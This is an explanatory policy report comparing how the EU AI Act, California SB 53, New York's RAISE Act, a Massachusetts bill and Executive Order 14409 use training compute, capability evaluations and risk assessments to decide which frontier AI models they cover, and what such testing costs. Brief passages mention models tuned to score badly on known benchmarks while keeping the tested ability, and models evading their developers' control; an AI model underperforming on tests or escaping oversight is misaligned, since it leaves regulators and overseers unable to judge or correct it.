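# Limits of risk assessments and capability evaluations as regulatory tools for frontier AI

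## What are capability evaluations, risk assessments and regulatory triggers?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. A risk assessment estimates how likely a model is to contribute to harm, and how severe the harm would be. Both matter to legislators because they seem like an obvious way to decide which models a law on dangerous AI should cover. Most existing laws instead use the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model as a proxy for danger.

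Regulators can study a few dozen models closely but not millions, so they need a rule for choosing which ones to study before anyone has examined them in detail. Hugging Face (2026), which runs a popular public site for sharing models, reported more than 2 million models there in 2025. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had found only 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated had used at least 10²⁵ operations in training, about half as many as OpenAI's GPT-4 used.

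### Triggers, thresholds and first filters

*Frontier models* are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. Precise definitions vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes models that outperform all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, and Epoch AI includes those in the top five by training compute at the time of release. All of these definitions cover different models as the field advances. That suits a description of the frontier but is awkward in a statute, because a competitor's release could move a developer in or out of scope.

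A *trigger* is the legal test that decides whether a model or developer is subject to a set of duties. A *threshold* is the value of the measured quantity at which the trigger applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of American banks, which face heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve if they have $250 billion or more in consolidated assets. The asset test is the trigger, and $250 billion is the threshold. The report identifies four things an AI trigger could measure: the developer (such as its headcount), the cost of making the model, the model's properties, and its impact once people use it.

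Capability evaluations measure the model itself. Bommasani and colleagues draw a parallel with the American limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million, which laboratories check. The comparison makes AI testing look better than it is, because the ability to help somebody attack a power grid has no unit or settled method of measurement, as lead content does.

A *first filter* is an easy-to-check trigger that selects models for closer examination without settling what safeguards they need. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose ecological risk assessments start by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration. If it does, a thorough study follows, because exceeding that concentration doesn't prove that wildlife is being harmed.

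*Training compute*, the usual first filter for AI, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that speed, 5,300 chips would take about ten weeks to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. In practice they would take longer, because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

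### Evaluations and assessments

Evaluators look for potential misuse mainly through automated tests, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026).

The typical automated test is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks scored the same way for every model. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and compare, but a high score on exam questions does not show that a model could be used to complete an attack.

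In *red-teaming*, people probe a model in an open-ended way for dangerous abilities or failures. For example, a virologist might spend a week trying to get a model to troubleshoot a failed experiment with a pathogen. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that these exercises end as soon as harmful content appears and rarely establish what a motivated person could have done with a web search.

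An *uplift study* supplies that comparison by measuring how people perform a task with and without a model's help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that "uplift" most commonly means the change in human performance that comes from access to AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates several such studies on biology. In one, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to the main outcome, though they gave a modest benefit at intermediate steps. In another, 57 novices did their tasks on a computer, and access to models increased their accuracy about fourfold. The results do not contradict each other, because the tasks were different, but a legislator who wanted a single uplift figure for a threshold would have to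 choose between laboratory and computer tasks.

Every method depends on *elicitation*, which means getting a model to perform at its best through prompts, tools, extra computing power or further training. Poor elicitation leads to *false negatives*, where the tester classes a dangerous model as safe. A *false positive* occurs when the tester classes a safe model as dangerous.

A *risk assessment* starts from such results and also considers conditions outside the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. In its example, a company that releases a system accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Other industries set limits in this form. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing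 should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

### From compute to capability to risk

Training compute is only indirectly linked to the risks that legislators worry about. According to Heim and Koessler, compute correlates with loss (the error in a model's predictions), loss correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk.

The first link, between compute and loss, is the firmest. Researchers have found that loss changes fairly smoothly with compute, in relationships known as scaling laws. The next link, between loss and capability, is looser. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, describes how early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some of the suddenness may come from the scoring, which counts each sum as either right or wrong. But regulators also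 care mainly about whether a model can do a task, so this explanation doesn't help them much.

Training compute is an incomplete measure of capability, partly because it does not reflect improvements in algorithms. According to an estimate cited in the law journal article, better algorithms for language models have contributed the equivalent of doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, performance that required 10²⁶ FLOP would require about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later.

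A model's capabilities also depend on what happens after the main training run. Heim and Koessler report that post-training improvements, such as fine-tuning on specialised data, can raise capabilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They still recommended counting only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. That advice is now dated because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, when a "reasoning" model works through a problem step by step before it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that existing regimes attach no duty to compute at the time of use. The safety report also describes distillation, in which a smaller model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger one, sometimes from as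 few as 1,000 examples, so the smaller model's own training compute is a poor guide to its abilities.

A capability evaluation gets around all of this, because the tester works with the finished model and the algorithms and post-training are already in it. What it leaves out is people. Koessler and colleagues name the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors and the preparedness of society, and they add that attackers may simply lack access to the model. For deliberate misuse, the simplest possible version of the sum is:

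extra harm per year ≈ attempts per year × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm per success

Suppose ten groups a year attempt some attack, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The model then causes an average of 0.2 extra successes a year, or one every five years. If safeguards keep half the groups from getting any help, the average falls to 0.1 a year. If a hundred groups try and the safeguards fail, it rises to two a year. The model's capability is the same in all three cases. An uplift study can at best estimate the increase in each group's chance of success, and no test of the model can show how many groups are trying. The risk of accidents has to be calculated differently, because it depends on how many people rely on the model and for what.

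The more closely a trigger tracks risk, the harder it is to measure. A developer can read training compute from its own records, but measuring capability takes an experiment, and estimating risk also requires guesses about what strangers will do. Koessler and colleagues conclude that, in principle, limits are best set in terms of risk, but that risk estimates are still too unreliable to determine decisions by themselves.

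### A trigger or a duty

A law can use the same evaluation for two quite different purposes, and much of the argument about evaluations goes wrong by confusing them.

If a statute covers every model that scores above 60% on a virology test, the evaluation is the trigger. Any developer whose model might plausibly score that high must run the test to learn whether the law applies, and can't find out until the model exists. A developer whose model scores 59% is exempt. If a statute instead covers every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and requires the developer to run the same test and report the result, the evaluation is a duty triggered by the amount of training compute. Only developers whom the law already covers must run the test. Their legal status is clear even if the result arrives after training, and they can explain an ambiguous result in the report.

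Objections to the first statute therefore do not necessarily apply to the second, though some do, at least in part. A test that misses an ability will miss it under either statute, and a developer has a motive to score low under the second too if a high score would require expensive safeguards. But a false negative does more damage when the evaluation is the trigger, because it takes the model out of the regulator's sight altogether. If the evaluation is a duty instead, the regulator receives a wrong report but still knows the model exists and can ask questions.

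Regulation can also combine compute thresholds with evaluations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a design in which a regulator can use evaluations to designate a model that falls below the compute threshold because of its capabilities. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. The evaluation is then a trigger again, but the regulator has to justify the designation, and the thousands of developers with harmless models don't have to do anything.

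Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter and more provisional duties. Compute would trigger notification, testing and some precautions, and test results would then help determine which safeguards a developer must keep. They call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", since the two are complements. That goes a little far, because one measure still has to be applied first, and if it misses a model, the duty to test won't apply to that model.

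### What makes a good trigger

Heim and Koessler give nearly the same six tests for a regulatory trigger as the law journal article. A good trigger tracks risk, can be measured without disputes over the method, and can be verified by outsiders. It spares small developers, and evading it puts a developer at a real disadvantage. A developer also knows early whether the trigger will apply, preferably before training, because some rules, such as those about training data, cannot be applied to a model that is already trained. Early knowledge matters even more given *internal deployment*, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. Bommasani and colleagues stress three of the tests: when a quantity becomes measurable, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it.

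Heim and Koessler gave each candidate a first-pass rating.

| Test of a good trigger | Training compute | Capability evaluations | Risk estimates | Examined under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Medium | Medium to high | High | How well can the risk from a model be estimated? |
| Easy to measure | High | Medium | Low | What does a test result show about a model's capabilities? |
| Available early | Yes | Before deployment, but not before development | Yes | When in a model's life can the results be known? |
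| Outsiders can verify it | High | Medium | Medium | Can test results be manipulated, and can outsiders check them? |
| Hard to evade | High | Low to medium | Medium | Can test results be manipulated, and can outsiders check them? |
| Spares small developers | High | Medium to high | Medium to high | What do capability evaluations and risk assessments cost? |

These ratings are the judgements of two researchers in 2024, and a few look generous. The "yes" for early risk estimates is true only in a weak sense, because an estimate made before training concerns a model that does not yet exist. The ratings for evasion are better justified. A developer who cuts training compute to stay under a threshold generally gets a weaker model, whereas one who tunes a model to do badly on a known benchmark may keep the ability the benchmark was meant to detect.

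Sources disagree about whether compute or evaluation results are easier to verify. Heim and Koessler prefer compute because the companies that rent out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model. Bommasani and colleagues observe that outsiders may be able to reproduce an evaluation, while checking compute may require monitoring a developer's computing resources. Both are right, but about different situations. Outsiders can rerun a test if they have adequate access to the model, which they lack while the developer keeps it in-house. Compute is hard for them to check without legal powers or a cooperative provider. Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it believed were below that threshold but could not confidently rule out. Where developers had published too little, it often inferred compute from benchmark scores, reversing the usual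 inference from compute to capability. In checks against known cases, those estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Verification matters because self-classification can fail without anyone noticing. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York, which let each company decide whether it was in scope and met with widespread "null compliance".

Compute thresholds have looked strongest when judged by whether they spare small developers. Heim and Koessler roughly estimate that the computing for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run cost about $7 million in 2024, and for a 10²⁶ FLOP run about $70 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argued that only a few companies were capable of frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Headcount would be a worse guide, since DeepSeek and even OpenAI are small companies by some conventional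 measures. But a fixed compute threshold spares fewer developers every year as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

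## What do current laws use as triggers?

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which frontier models their laws cover, and the Massachusetts Senate has voted to do the same. In all four places, capability evaluations and risk assessments are mainly duties that apply to developers once compute has brought them into scope. By contrast, under a US executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to select models for a government review, which developers may in theory decline.

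### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a capability test but uses training compute as a proxy for it. Article 51 classifies models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" if they have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, as measured by benchmarks and other technical tools. The same article presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities, so a developer can work out whether the presumption applies by counting operations, without an agreed benchmark.

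The EU's compute count includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving work out of the main training run. A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. Because developers plan their compute budgets in advance, the Commission can receive the notice before the model is finished.

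A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue, along with its notification, that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of some specific characteristic. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class. Test results are the obvious evidence to submit, so this is one place where a capability evaluation can settle a model's legal status. The requirement is a fairly light burden because only developers that want an exemption have to make the case.

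The word "exceptionally" suggests that legislators expected few exemptions, but the definition may lead to more over time. High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the best models of the day, whereas the 10²⁵ threshold is fixed. GPT-4 will always exceed it, although it has not been a frontier model for a long time. A developer that trains a model as capable as GPT-4 today also crosses the threshold, but can reasonably argue that the presumption is wrong for its model.

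The Commission can also bring in a model that falls below the threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, and it has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include:

- the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the size or quality of the training data
- training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
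- benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and which tools it can use
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end-users

The last two criteria measure exposure rather than a model's capabilities. They bring Annex XIII closer to a risk-based trigger than anything else in current law, but the trigger is crude because the number of business users is weak evidence of how many people want to build a weapon. The Annex sets no weights or pass mark, so the Commission has to judge each case and justify each designation. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

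Once a model is in the class, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that developers may follow to show compliance. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Commission can also run its own evaluations if a developer's documents are not enough to determine whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk.

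These duties began on 2 August 2025. The Act lets the Commission enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act, known as the "digital omnibus". The proposed delays mainly concerned a separate category, high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring, and the proposal did not include a new compute threshold. The Commission can change the threshold separately by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

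### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with no additional capability test. A developer can't rebut the classification, and no official can designate a model below the threshold. The law therefore covers a mediocre model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations but not a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵, even if the latter outperforms every other model.

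The rule's drafters counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the compute threshold as well as the original training run, although Heim and Koessler had advised against this. They also defined a frontier developer to include anyone who has started training a model and intends to use enough compute to meet the threshold. A company can therefore come under the law on the first day of a training run, long before there is anything to evaluate.

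The developer's duties then depend on its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model when it releases it, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and avoid making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A *large* frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue including its affiliates', must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. Revenue indicates which developers can afford this work, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous their models are. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would not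 have to publish a risk assessment.

SB 53 includes capability thresholds but lets each developer set its own. A developer's framework must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it will do when a model reaches one. The state doesn't specify a test or a passing score, but it can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework. This gives developers an incentive to set vague thresholds, because strict ones create more legal exposure.

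The statute is more specific about harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition puts numbers on severity but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material", whereas aviation regulators set a number for it. This vagueness matters less because the definition determines only what a developer must assess. If it also determined who was covered, any developer could dispute what "material" means.

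California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to act on them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to them, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria. The department must also keep the definition aimed at the frontier, which will probably mean raising the threshold. It could recommend a capability trigger, but those three criteria would count against it.

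New York's legislature passed a more ambitious bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Its threshold combined 10²⁶ operations with a training cost above $100 million, and it also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. It barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", so whether a product could go on sale would have depended on a risk assessment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. The amended act uses 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, drops the ban, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

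Illinois has followed, and all three states have now enacted oversight built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois also requires an annual third-party safety audit, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The audit applies to developers already in scope and does not determine which developers the law covers.

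### The Massachusetts proposal

Massachusetts may require more than any of them without changing the trigger. Its Senate passed a frontier AI chapter in July 2026 as part of an economic development bill. The underlying text, *Senate No. 3178*, repeats California's definitions almost word for word, including the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. An amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), adds three layers of checks for large frontier developers.

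Under the amendment, a developer must publish a risk report at least every 180 days. In it, the developer must estimate how much of each type of catastrophic risk remains after safeguards and give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. Each year, a third party must audit whether the developer has complied with the older duties, such as following its own framework. Separately, an independent evaluator must assess the models themselves for every type of catastrophic risk. The evaluator gets access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted documents, and must state in its published report whether it disagrees with the developer's risk estimate.

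The Senate's press release, *Economic Development Bill* (2026), describes these independent tests as happening every four months, but the bill's wording may require them more often. A developer must engage an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report, and evaluations can't be more than 120 days apart. If a developer publishes reports 180 days apart and has an evaluation done promptly after each one, those evaluations will be at least 150 days apart, so it needs another in between, for a total of about four a year. It could need only three if it published its risk reports every 120 days instead.

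One clause within the law uses capability as a kind of trigger. The risk report has to cover every frontier model the developer has released, plus any internal model whose capabilities "materially exceed" those of its released models. The developer therefore has to test any internal model to compare it with the released ones. An error in this comparison does limited damage, because an outside evaluator will examine the developer's best models within months.

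Nothing in the amendment lets the evaluator or the state stop a release. If an evaluator concludes that a model is far more dangerous than its developer has estimated, the consequence is a public report that contains the disagreement. (How independent such an evaluator can be when the developer pays it is a problem taken up under "Can test results be manipulated, and can outsiders check them?".)

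It is uncertain whether any of this will become law. According to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), the state's House of Representatives passed its own version of the bill, without frontier AI provisions, by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July. A committee of three senators and three representatives has been trying to reconcile the two chambers' versions since 30 July. If it doesn't finish by 5 January 2027, the bill expires with the session. Under the amendment, audits and evaluations would start on 1 January 2027 at the earliest.

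Anthropic and several safety groups support the AI provisions in Massachusetts, while OpenAI and Google oppose them, according to a report in *The Information* relayed by PYMNTS. OpenAI's policy executives suggested that Massachusetts require something like the annual audits in Illinois, and warned against "fragmented oversight" across the country. The dispute is over how often and how deeply outsiders should examine a covered developer, and none of the reported objections concerns the compute threshold.

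### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The order contains no compute threshold or revenue test.

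The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order describes the partners' early access as a way to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The 30-day period therefore comes before a limited release, and the public release may come later.

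The order's trigger is almost purely a capability evaluation. This avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds, because a small model that is very good at breaking into computers can qualify and a huge one that isn't can be left out. But the order covers a much narrower range of risks than the EU or state laws. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was no better than its predecessors at hacking would not qualify. The order also doesn't call for a risk assessment that would consider who might use the model and what safeguards it has.

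A classified benchmark leaves developers with much less certainty, because they have to build enough of a model to test and then ask the government. Keeping the benchmark classified makes it harder for a company to train a model to fail the test. But outsiders can't check whether the test measures what it should, and companies can't plan around a score they don't know.

The order is not entirely clear about what the NSA director decides. It gives the director "such a determination" right after a phrase about determining the threshold, and this could mean setting the general standard, classifying each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads it as both and objects that one official then writes and applies the standard without an outside check for mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded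 research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, and leave the final decision with the agencies.

The scheme also has gaps because it is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists three ways the review could miss something: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the time allowed might be too short to find the risks. Only the narrow criteria are a fault of the trigger, since a voluntary scheme that used a compute threshold would have the other two problems as well.

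### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework at about the deadline. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News on 3 August but gave no details of the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it. By September a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had been largely left out of the preview that bigger companies received.

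The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown at that time, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether taking part prevents a developer from sharing a model with other governments. The public also doesn't know what score counts as dangerous, or how hard the testers try to elicit a model's best performance. It is reasonable to keep the hacking tasks classified, because published tasks would soon lose their value as a test and might help attackers. But that doesn't explain why the procedure has to be secret, including how a developer applies, how long the government may take, and what happens if the developer disagrees.

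### Voluntary review or licensing?

The order expressly rules out using its review provisions to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. Critics from different political camps think the government has created one anyway. Less than four weeks after the signing, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank generally sympathetic to the technology industry, published *What Should Be Done* (2026), which argued that a nominally voluntary testing programme was really an involuntary pre-approval regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued this at greater length.

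That case rests on what happened in June and July. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and said that, at the government's request, it was releasing the model first to a small group of partners whose identities it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. The Center for American Progress argues that a company isn't volunteering in any ordinary sense when it has just seen the government take a competitor's product off the market.

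An article in Just Security, a site on law and national security, argues that the order can't impose licensing because that would require authority from a statute, the order invokes none, and courts would quickly block an attempt without it. This is a good answer to the claim that the order is a licensing law, but it doesn't address the critics' practical point, because the pressure on OpenAI came from export controls, which rest on separate powers. A developer that is free to decline the review can still have good reason to fear what the Commerce Department will do next.

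The government restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 before the 60 days for setting a threshold had run out. Officials evidently judged these particular models too capable at hacking. They may have been right, and even the Center for American Progress allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But without a published threshold, no other developer could work out whether its own next model would be treated the same way. The lack of a threshold also explains the critics' worry about favouritism, since outsiders can't tell whether a decision was based on test results or a grudge.

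### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace this arrangement with a statute. One attempt is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the Center for American Progress described in August as recently introduced and grouped with an AI Kill Switch Act as an early effort to address these problems. It is still a bill, so it imposes no duties. If both chambers do not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Congressional Research Service mentions two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 outlines transparency rules and security testing for frontier models.

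### How the schemes treat the same model

Suppose a company uses 10²⁴ FLOP to distil a small model from somebody else's large one, and the result is among the best in the world at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model would not be a frontier model under California law or the Massachusetts bill, whatever it can do. In the EU it falls below the threshold for the presumption, but the Commission could designate it if somebody noticed and made the case. The federal order would probably cover it, provided that the company came forward. If the dangerous skill were virology instead of hacking, the federal order would not apply, and the model would be covered only if the Commission designated it.

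A very expensive model with unremarkable abilities gets the opposite treatment. California covers it with no exemption, the EU covers it unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise, and the NSA would have no reason to select it. Its developer has to do some paperwork and testing, but that burden falls on a company that could afford 10²⁶ operations. The small hacking model could do far more harm to other people, and only the designation route and the federal benchmark offer any chance of catching it, provided somebody tests it first.

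| Scheme, with status in December 2026 | Trigger | Role of evaluations | Role of risk assessments | Who decides who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP; or designation by the Commission | Evidence for rebuttal or designation; a duty for covered models | A duty for covered models; market reach also counts towards designation | The developer counts its compute and notifies; the Commission rules on rebuttals and designations |
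| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Large developers test against capability thresholds they set themselves | Large developers publish summaries and report on internal use | The developer classifies itself; the attorney general can sue |
| New York RAISE Act (takes effect 1 January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Much as in California | Much as in California | The developer classifies itself, under state oversight |
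| Massachusetts Senate text (in conference, not law) | More than 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Independent evaluation at least every 120 days | Public risk report at least every 180 days, which the evaluator reviews | The developer classifies itself; the attorney general can sue |
| Executive Order 14409 (in effect, voluntary) | Score on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities | The evaluation is the trigger | None specified | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials |

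## What do capability evaluations and risk assessments cost?

A thorough examination of one frontier model probably costs a few million dollars, or about 1% to 2% of the cost of training it, so cost is a poor reason to excuse the largest developers from testing. If test results determined whether the law applied, however, every developer would have to test to find out, and much of the cost is the same however small the model is. Cost is therefore a much stronger reason not to use test results to decide whom the law covers.

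### Computing

The best public figures are for agent benchmarks, in which a model works through multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a public project that reports the cost and accuracy of each agent (a model plus the software that lets it use tools). The project spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks, or roughly $4,400 per model, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a lower figure, a median of about $800 in fees for one agent to complete eight benchmarks. The average per model is higher because a few models are very expensive to run and the leaderboard tests models with more than one set of tools.

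The Hugging Face article also collects prices for single benchmarks, several of them based on models that are now old:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 reported software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need research and tools | $8 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Works on seven AI research engineering problems | $140 to $840 |
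| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 past data-science competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicates 20 machine-learning papers | About $9,500 |

The ranges are wide partly because elicitation affects the price. In one $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups, costs on identical tasks differed by a factor of 33. Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better result. On a test of web browsing, one agent cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. If a statute required "state-of-the-art elicitation", developers would not know how many set-ups they had to pay for.

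Testers also need to repeat their runs, because attackers can try many times. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 10% of attempts, a single attempt has a 90% chance of missing the ability, while eight attempts have a 57% chance of producing at least one success. Hugging Face calculates that running every test eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost to about $320,000, or $36,000 per model.

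### People

Most of the other costs are for skilled labour, and public sources report the amount of work more often than the price.

Someone has to write the tasks and decide what counts as success. PaperBench, for example, has 8,316 separate grading criteria for its 20 papers. Tasks also need maintenance. In the original version of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. In December 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had to remove one of its τ-bench set-ups because data had leaked into it.

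A model's score means more if testers know how well people do on the same tasks, but measuring this human baseline can cost far more than running the model. RE-Bench's baseline took 71 attempts by experts, each limited to eight hours. If every expert used the full time and charged $200 an hour, the baseline would have cost about $114,000, compared with at most $840 in computing for one pass by a model.

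Red-teaming needs people who know how an attack would work, such as virologists or professional hackers. Five of them working for two weeks at $200 an hour would cost $80,000. Uplift studies need fewer experts but many more participants, plus supervisors and sometimes a laboratory. Organisers can't save much by simplifying the study, because, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out, the results depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they do. A study of students over one afternoon would be cheap, but it would reveal little about what a determined group could do in six months.

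Evaluators then have to interpret the results. On two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, errors in the test environment occurred in about 40% of runs, so a low score may reflect broken software instead of a weak model. Automated graders help, and using one to grade all of PaperBench costs only $1,320. A risk assessment takes more work, because assessors also have to study likely attackers, test the safeguards and defend their judgement in writing. The Massachusetts proposal would require them to do this at least every 180 days.

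### Why better models cost more to test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release. Its July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*, is about how much computing agents need to show what they can do. AISI measured this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and that developers charge for. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a job that would take a person one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's.

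The price of an evaluation depends heavily on how many tokens each task needs. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, an hour-long task that needs 2 million tokens costs $10 per attempt, and a suite of 100 such tasks with eight attempts each costs $8,000. If a week-long task needs a billion tokens, a suite of 100 with eight attempts each costs $4 million.

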